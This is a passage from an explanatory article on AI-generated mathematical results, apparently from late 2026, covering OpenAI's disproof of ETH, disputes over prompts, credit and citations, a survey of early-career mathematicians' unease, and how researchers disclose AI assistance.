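| Proofs that needed repairs | 14 |

Leech and colleagues considered the repairs normal for research mathematics. The missing prompts are harder to excuse, because without them nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much guidance the model received. OpenAI also published what it called reasoning traces for the same ten results. Leech and colleagues described these as compressed summaries of the model's attempts.

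In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) wrote that OpenAI's description of its method "would never pass peer review". He could not tell whether the system produced a proof in one attempt or by repeatedly correcting itself with Lean, so he could not judge whether its ability would extend beyond mathematics. He also said, wrongly, that nothing was known about the failure rate; the company had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it tried. His other questions are relevant to what the disproof implies about AI but do not affect whether ETH is false.

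The objection to unpaid work is that OpenAI gets the publicity for solving a famous problem, while academics, whose salaries come from universities and public grants, spend months making the solution understandable. A young mathematician who answered an October survey suggested that companies should hire people to rewrite the papers and cite the relevant techniques, which would at least create jobs.

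Paying the shepherds would cause a different problem, however, by making their verdicts harder to trust. The three experts on ETH took no money from OpenAI, so this concern does not apply to their eventual verdict. A company could fund the work without influencing the verdict if an independent body held the money and chose the reviewers. Paying people to rewrite a paper would raise fewer doubts than paying them to judge it.

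The company also controls the timing and the choice of problems. The shepherds advised OpenAI on whether and how to publish, but only after its model had finished. Competition between companies influenced at least one earlier choice. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that OpenAI began work on the Navier–Stokes problem on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems. "We were curious if ours could do it too", its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote. OpenAI put roughly 10,000 agents on the remaining problems, at a cost in the millions of dollars, a scale no university department could match.

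### Credit for the ideas

The complaints about credit started with ten results that OpenAI announced in August. The company wrote in its press release that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* describes two cases in which mathematicians found that the proofs drew on recent work.

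One result concerned how densely balls can fill a space of very many dimensions. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said that its central argument came from a 2016 paper by him and a collaborator, which OpenAI had not credited. He called the omission systematic and said that it pointed to research misconduct. *On OpenAI's sloppiness in citations*, a complaint on Yeshiva's website, adds that a Google search for four obvious keywords returned the 2016 paper first, though OpenAI's own paper ranked above it an hour later.

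The other result was the first example of a group that is not sofic, meaning that simpler groups cannot approximate it in a certain way. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge traced the main step to papers from 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, still called the combination "creative and at the same time elementary". Fournier-Facio thought OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to give proper credit in their paper, and blamed the exaggeration on the company's publicity. OpenAI corrected the press release, said it met the standards expected of human mathematicians and promised small updates to the paper.

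The search result is strong evidence of carelessness, but Fournier-Facio's account makes it less likely that there was a policy of hiding sources. The false claim that a decade had passed without progress may have done more harm than a missing reference, because far more people read a press release than a 250-page paper.

Some researchers felt wronged when OpenAI built on their work, but Yuen did not. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he discusses another August result, which strengthened a theorem he had proved in 2016. He had always meant to return to the problem, and had tried GPT-5.5 on it a month earlier without much success. He was gratified that the new proof started where his paper had stopped.

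The September dispute was more serious because it involved unpublished work. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, had been working on questions close to Navier–Stokes. According to Axios, Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had pursued a research direction it learned about from him and Alpöge, and whether private material from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, had contributed. He also alleged that Bubeck had pressed to have Alpöge removed as an author because Alpöge worked for a competitor.

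OpenAI said it had not accessed either man's user data for the proof. It said de-identified data from their use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it could not rule this out. Altman said that once OpenAI could see the other work, the two approaches appeared different. Such a difference would be good evidence against copying a proof, but not against learning from a rumour that the problem was within reach.

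Research on what remains of ETH follows the custom that Miller was defending. Brunner and colleagues credit several people with the idea of Weak ETH, and they list their group's name first among the authors to show that its seven members contributed equally. By contrast, OpenAI's paper names the company as its author and, according to 凤凰网, Anthropic's names only Claude.

### Early-career researchers

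Students and postdocs have to choose careers now, while established professors can wait to see how mathematics changes. For *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), three early-career mathematicians at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, surveyed graduate students and postdocs with an anonymous online form. They circulated it from 17 September to 8 October through department mailing lists, group chats and word of mouth, and received 268 responses from nearly 60 institutions, most of them in the United States. About 85% of respondents were graduate students and the rest were postdocs. Most worked in pure mathematics, and some in theoretical computer science.

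Of the 266 respondents to the question, 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. Brandenberger and colleagues warn that the survey was not a rigorous scientific study. Participation was voluntary, and people with strong feelings may have been more likely to respond. The question also covered only the direction of the change, so a small new doubt counts as much as a decision to leave. Almost everyone answered before the release of 6 October, and the form closed more than two weeks before the ETH announcements. The result therefore shows widespread unease before the disproof but cannot measure the disproof's effect.

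The written answers give reasons for the unease. One student's research group presented unfinished work to a visitor, who then privately sent the group's leader an AI-generated proof of one of the problems. Another respondent wrote of being "afraid to share my ongoing work with people" and had seen an AI announcement ruin collaborators' papers. A third no longer dared to list open problems at the end of a paper. If many researchers react this way, they will lose some of the informal exchange that helps them find problems and collaborators.

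Several answers bear on the idea that people should explain what AI proves. One respondent had repeatedly been given AI-generated proofs to check by professors, and felt this reduced their role "from collaborator to machine checker". Another expected that a job consisting mainly of digesting proofs would be unpleasant. A senior theorist who has thought about ETH for 27 years may enjoy taking apart a disproof of it, but a student who has never found a proof without help gets much less from the same exercise.

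For this reason, one respondent asked supervisors to keep giving students small projects that AI could do. The respondent's first paper had come from a routine calculation that an older student, who became their mentor, passed on to them. The follow-up work on ETH contained many tasks of this kind, such as tracing constants through a published recursion. Researchers working with AI models finished much of the follow-up work within a week.

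Other respondents welcomed the change. One had become more productive but more pessimistic, expecting AI to overtake them within a year. Another hoped it would end the pressure to publish constantly. A third had always cared more about knowing the answer than finding it.

### Free access and AI-assisted explanations

On 16 November, OpenAI announced free access to its frontier models for 200,000 researchers worldwide, according to its *Science* page. The cost of access is a problem. Of the 181 survey respondents who said how they paid for an AI subscription, 62% paid at least part of the cost themselves, and only 12% had free access from an AI company. Free access will help students whose departments do not pay.

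It does less to close the gap between universities and companies, because an internal model disproved ETH. It may also send more unpublished research through OpenAI's systems, which was Buckmaster's concern. Axios notes that OpenAI does not train on data from enterprise customers by default, but users with personal accounts have to opt out.

Researchers already use these tools to explain the disproofs, so AI output and human understanding are hard to separate cleanly. Majdoddin disclosed an especially large role for AI in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, which is dated four days after the announcements. Two Claude models searched the literature, developed the proofs, wrote and ran the programs, drafted the text and checked it against its sources. Majdoddin chose the questions and the direction of the work, decided on every statement and took full responsibility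 for the content.

In the elementary refutation that Cook presented, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass said that the main ideas were their own and that ChatGPT played a supporting role. By these accounts, Mazor and Pass worked more like traditional mathematicians, while Majdoddin acted more like the supervisor of a research group. Both papers can help readers understand the result, regardless of who found the individual steps.

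But readers have to take such statements on trust. One doctoral student in the survey, who avoided AI and had fewer publications than students who used it, doubted that people were honest about how much they relied on it.
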